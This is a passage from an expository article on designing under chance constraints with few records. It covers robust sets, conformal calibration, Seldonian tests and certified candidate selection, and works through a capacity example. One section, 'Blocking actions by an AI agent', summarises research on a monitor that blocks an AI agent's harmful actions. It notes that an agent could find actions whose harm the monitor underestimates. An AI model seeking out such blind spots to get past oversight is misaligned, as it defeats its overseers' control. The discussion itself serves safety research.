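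Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply this margin to choosing among a finite list of strategies, such as maintenance schedules that must stay within a budget of crew-hours. To cover every strategy, they multiply 2/β in the formula by the number of strategies. One of their cases uses data from a health app trial with 349 participants and 17 strategies for sending prompts. The margin in that case is about 10 percentage points, so for a strategy that passes at a 20% limit, the guarantee is only that the true chance of breaking the constraint is at most about 30%. Simulating more outcomes for the same participants doesn't shrink the margin, because the number of independent people stays the same.

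Kim and Jang also show that, with high probability, the chosen strategy is nearly as good as the best one that meets the stricter limit ε − r. They explain that no such guarantee can hold against the best strategy at the original limit ε, because an unlucky sample can always exclude a strategy whose risk is exactly ε.

#### Subtracting from the limit or dividing it

How much the planner must tighten the limit depends on how they measure the distance between distributions. If the set contains every distribution that differs from a central one by at most r in the probability of any event (the total variation distance), the stricter limit is again ε − r. No decision can meet that limit when ε is less than r. If instead no distribution in the set gives any event more than M times its probability under the central distribution, the stricter limit is ε/M, which is always positive.

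Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared five distances using 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the central distribution that needed the smallest ambiguity set to cover all 25. With the ratio M, a 1% limit fell to 0.49%. With the χ² distance (the average squared relative difference between the two densities), it fell to 0.03%. With the other three, including total variation, it fell to zero, so only a design with no risk could pass.

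The ratio is infinite if any distribution in the set has a heavier tail than the central one, so the planner has to optimise under an unusually wide central distribution. In this test its standard deviation was 2.03, compared with 1.48 to 1.75 for the other distances. The planner also can't use records alone to bound the ratio in a tail that they don't reach, and so has to assume a family of distributions or take the bound from elsewhere.

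#### Turning a shortage of records into a need for simulation

Lam and Li designed their method for planners who trust a family of distributions but have too few records for the scenario approach. It has four steps:

1. Fit the family by maximum likelihood, and surround the fitted distribution with a χ² ball of radius λ = q/n. Here q is the 95% quantile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom for each unknown parameter.
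2. Convert the limit ε into a stricter limit for the fitted distribution: ε′ = ε − [√(λ² + 4λε(1 − ε)) − (1 − 2ε)λ]/(2λ + 2), or zero if this is negative.
3. Draw enough scenarios from the fitted distribution for the scenario approach to guarantee the limit ε′ with confidence 1 − β.
4. Find the cheapest design that succeeds in all of them.

If the ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − α, the design is safe with probability at least 1 − α − β. When records are scarce, the method needs more scenarios, which a computer can generate.

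For the planner with ten demands, λ is 0.384 and a 5% limit becomes 0.52%. With 100 records it would be 2.2%, and with 1,000 records 3.8%. Enforcing 0.52% exactly under the fitted exponential gives a capacity of 420. However, the method is meant for problems where an exact calculation is impossible, so it uses simulated scenarios, and with β = 1% it needs about 880 of them. The capacity must then cover the largest simulated demand, which averages about 590. Simulation therefore adds about 170 to the capacity, more than the increase from 279 to 420.

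The guarantee for the ball is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact only as the number of records grows. With ten records in this example, a planner who enforces 0.52% exactly under the fitted model gets a safe capacity for 93.5% of datasets, slightly below the intended 95%. The shortfall matters because the method is meant for small samples.

In most of Lam and Li's tests, the designs were much safer than necessary. One problem had ten decision variables, a 5% limit on the violation probability, and 80 records from a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean. The scenario approach alone would have needed 371 records. The new method used 2,349 generated scenarios, and the true violation probability averaged 0.15%. In a related test, the violation probability averaged 1.8% with a robust formulation built specifically for the Gaussian case, and the new method's objective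 value was about 10% worse than that formulation's.

Part of this excess comes from drawing the scenarios from the fitted distribution. Suppose a Gaussian quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between −1 and 1. An event with probability 5% under the central distribution can have a probability of 26% under another distribution in this range. If the planner draws from an equal mixture of the distributions with means −1 and 1, an event with probability 5% under the mixture has a probability of at most 10% under any distribution in the range. In a ten-dimensional problem with five records, mixing over possible means in this way cut the number of draws from about 286,000 to 84,000.

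Lam and Li warn that their method suits families with a moderate number of parameters. Sets built without assuming a family can grow much faster as the number of uncertain quantities increases. Lam and Qian cite results for sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With n samples and m uncertain quantities, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks like n^(−1/m). With ten quantities, halving the radius would take about a thousand times as much data.

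### Setting aside data to calibrate the design

Lam and Qian attribute this growth to trying to ensure that every design that passes the constraint is safe, even though the planner will build only one. Holding back some of the records lets the planner focus on the designs that could be chosen.

#### Learning a region and then sizing it

Hong and colleagues divide the records into two groups. The planner uses one group to learn the shape of a region where most outcomes fall, for example an ellipsoid around past combinations of demand and sunshine. The planner then enlarges the region until it contains enough of the records in the other group, and looks for the cheapest design that works for every outcome inside it.

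If the region holds at least 95% of the true probability, the design fails at most 5% of the time. Sizing the region means choosing a single number, like choosing a capacity. The calibration group therefore needs only 59 records, the same as the held-out test, regardless of the number of decision variables. The scenario approach needs 181 records for 5 variables and 2,331 for 100.

This method needs only a small sample, but it can make the design much more expensive. It requires the design to succeed everywhere in a region that holds 95% of the days, which is stricter than succeeding on 95% of days. Lam and Qian give the example of a constraint on a weighted sum of independent Gaussian quantities, which needs a margin of 1.64 standard deviations however many quantities there are. For 100 quantities, an ellipsoid that holds 95% of the probability has a radius of 11.2 standard deviations, so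 the design carries nearly seven times the necessary margin. Hong and colleagues try to reduce this excess by learning tighter shapes, such as a union of several ellipsoids for clustered data.

#### Selecting along a path

Most methods that add caution have one setting that controls how much, such as the radius of an ambiguity set or the number of scenarios. Lam and Qian split the records into two groups and solve the problem on the first group for a range of values of this setting, which produces designs from risky to overbuilt. They then choose the cheapest design whose failure rate on the second group, plus a margin, stays within the limit.

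The simplest margin is 1.645 standard errors, for 95% confidence. With 400 held-out records and a 5% limit on risk, this margin lets a design fail at most 13 times. The exact binomial limit is 12, because a design whose true risk is exactly 5% has a 6.1% chance of failing 13 times or fewer, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence permits.

Correcting for the number of designs is unnecessary when the designs lie on a path where each step towards caution removes some failures and adds none, as in the capacity example. If any unsafe design on such a path passes, a design with a risk exactly at the limit passes too, so the chance of passing an unsafe design is no higher for a thousand designs than for one.

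If different designs fail on different days, the planner needs a larger margin. Lam and Qian calculate it from the estimated correlations between the designs. For twenty independent designs, their margin allows 10 failures in 400. But they use a Gaussian approximation, which is poor for rare failures. If all twenty designs were exactly at the risk limit, at least one would pass 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An exact calculation, corrected for twenty designs, allows only 8 failures.

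#### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses held-out data in a similar way, but its guarantee usually holds on average over datasets. If n past records and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. A planner who sets the capacity to the largest of 19 held-out demands therefore has an average probability of 1/20 of falling short.

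| Limit | Records for the average promise | Records for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Zhao and colleagues' conformal predictive programming applies this ranking argument to chance constraints, with guarantees of both kinds. The average guarantee applies when the planner adjusts the design by the amount that the held-out records require. It doesn't make 19 records a valid pass-or-fail test, because a design that fails 8% of the time still has a 21% chance of getting through them without a failure.

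*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle et al., 2025) deals with constraints that a model has learned from data. The method measures the model's errors on held-out designs and uses them to add a safety margin to the constraint given to the optimiser. This margin suits designs like the held-out ones, but the optimiser's choice is not one of them. The guarantee therefore relies on a conditional independence assumption, roughly that knowing the optimiser selected a design gives no further information about whether the margin is large enough.

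This assumption is doubtful whenever model errors make designs look cheap or safe. In the earlier table of seven designs, the cheapest design with a given stated risk was always riskier than stated, so being selected was a sign that a design's risk was understated. The padding that Thind and colleagues tuned on random designs ran into the same problem. Ovalle and colleagues reached their target rates in their own experiments, so the assumption can be good enough in practice. A planner can check it by testing the designs returned by many runs, provided that a simulator or real trials can show their true risk.

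#### Algorithms that may decline to answer

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues described Seldonian algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* in 2019. The user defines the behaviour to avoid and the acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a system that shows it. The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to find a promising candidate and the other to test its safety once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The researchers applied the idea to predicting students' grades without bias between the sexes and to adjusting insulin doses.

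While searching, the algorithm uses only the first part of the data to predict whether each candidate would pass the later test. Without this prediction, it would tend to pick a candidate right at the limit, which would usually fail. The guarantee holds with a given level of confidence, and returning no design counts as safe. A utility that has to build something would therefore need a fallback design. Refusals are common when there are few records, because a test on so little data rejects many safe designs.

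The safety test assumes that future cases resemble the test data. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption for cases where the mix of groups in the population changes between training and use. The user has to supply information about the new mix, such as a range for each group's share.

### Generating many candidates and certifying one

Dumouchelle and colleagues' method, ACCESS (Adaptive Chance-Constrained Exploration via Structured Sampling), separates optimising from checking. It solves thousands of small problems with one scenario each, instead of one large problem with all the scenarios.

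Each small problem has two adjustable numbers, one that tightens the constraints and one that blends the sampled scenario with average conditions. For each of 1,000 sampled scenarios, a search tries 15 pairs of these numbers, scores the designs on 10,000 further scenarios and keeps the best design that passes. A final test evaluates the 1,000 candidates on a million new scenarios. A certified version requires each candidate to satisfy the limit with the 0.22-point margin described earlier, which covers all 1,000 candidates at once.

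The margin is small because it corrects for only 1,000 candidates instead of every possible design. A problem of choosing among 100 items has 2^100 possible selections. A sample average approximation with 1,000 scenarios would need a margin of 19 percentage points to cover them all with the same inequality.

The main experiments covered three kinds of problem in three sizes, with Gaussian uncertainty and limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. The certified version returned a safe design every time, with an average objective value at most 0.64% worse than the best that any method found. The uncertified version came within 0.04% of the best, but 7 of its 540 designs broke the limit. Sample average approximation did much worse on the large problems. In the largest matching problems, for example, 65%, 80% and 40% of its designs were safe at the 10%, 5% and 1% limits.

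ACCESS was also faster on the hard problems, taking about two minutes on the largest item-selection problems, where sample average approximation reached its one-hour limit. It was slower on the smallest shortest-path problems, taking 81 seconds when sample average approximation took about one second. The times are not directly comparable because ACCESS ran on 40 parallel processes and a powerful graphics processor, while sample average approximation used six processor threads.

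This method requires a distribution the planner can sample a million times. If that distribution is a model fitted to ten demands, the certificate applies to the model's violation probability, not the true one. With the fitted mean of 80, the certified version could give a capacity of about 243, where the true risk is 8.8%.

The planner can adapt the idea to scarce data in two ways. One is to draw the scenarios from a predictive distribution, drawing a plausible mean first and then a demand given that mean, so that the certificate accounts for estimation error. The other is to certify the candidates on real records. With 1,000 candidates and a 5% limit, 194 held-out records without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 59 for a single candidate.

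### Blocking actions by an AI agent

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a related problem, in which a separate system blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Different theories of how the world works can fit the same data but give very different probabilities of harm. The paper therefore proposes searching for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic about the action, and using the probability of harm under that theory.

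A simple version of the argument works as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior probability, and update it as data arrive.
2. Consider the inverse of the true theory's updated probability. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this inverse never rises above its starting value.
3. The chance that the inverse ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value is then at most δ, by a standard result called Ville's inequality.
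4. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least a fraction δ of its prior probability.
5. The system keeps every theory that meets this condition, and blocks an action if any of them puts the probability of harm above the threshold.

The argument doesn't require independent data, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. As long as the true theory is in the set, the bound also holds for every action at once, so it still holds if the agent searches for actions whose risk is underestimated.

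The capacity example shows how much extra capacity the cautious bound can require. Suppose there are twenty theories, which put mean demand at 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 400, each with a prior probability of 5%. After the ten demands, and with δ = 5%, the theories with means from 40 to 240 remain. For a capacity of 240, the fitted exponential gives a 5% chance of a shortage, the average over all theories gives 9.4%, and the cautious bound is 37%. The true chance is 9.1%, so the average over theories is almost exactly right here, while the cautious system would block any capacity below 719.

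A system this cautious might block so many useful actions that its operators would switch it off. Lowering δ to get more confidence makes it block even more, because more theories stay in the set. The method also requires the true theory to be on the list, and nobody can write such a list for an agent acting in the world. Someone must also define harm precisely enough to give it a probability. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory is a hard optimisation problem, and a real system would have to approximate the solution with a neural network. The agent could then find actions for which the network's estimate of the probability of harm is too low, and the selection effect would return. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and leave turning them into practical safeguards as an open problem.

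### Choosing a remedy

For the ten demands with an average of 80, the rules that assume an exponential distribution compare as follows.

| Rule | Capacity | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in decision | 240 | 9.1% |
| Predictive distribution, or aiming at 3.0% | 279 | 6.1% |
| χ² ball, enforced exactly | 420 | 1.5% |
| Largest mean within the 95% confidence bound | 442 | 1.2% |
| Cautious bound over twenty theories | 719 | 0.1% |

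The correct capacity is 300. Someone who makes many similar decisions, such as a retailer stocking hundreds of products, can reasonably use a predictive distribution, because shortfalls and excesses average out. A utility that builds one plant has more reason to want the confidence guarantee. This guarantee requires 84% more capacity than the plug-in rule with ten records, but only about 19% more with 100, so collecting more data may be cheaper than building the larger plant.

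For a 5% limit, a planner with fewer than 19 records has to assume a family of distributions to get either the average promise or the 95% confidence promise. With 19 to 58 records, the ranking argument gives the average promise without that assumption. With 59 or more, the planner can calibrate a single capacity or region with 95% confidence, though a few hundred records are better because the test can then allow some failures. With a trusted simulator, the number of records no longer limits the planner, and generating many candidates and certifying one is the strongest choice for hard problems.

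The assumed family matters more when the limit on the failure probability is stricter. The exponential distribution in the example and the heavy-tailed distribution from earlier both have a mean of 100. If the planner knew the distribution exactly, a 5% limit would require a capacity of 300 for the exponential and 343 for the heavy-tailed one. A 0.1% limit would require 691 and 1,800. No adjustment for estimation error within the exponential family closes that gap, because the adjustment shrinks as records accumulate while the gap stays the same. With a limit that strict and fewer than about a thousand records, the planner should compute the design under several tail shapes and look beyond the records for evidence about the tail, such as physical limits on demand or longer histories from similar sites.
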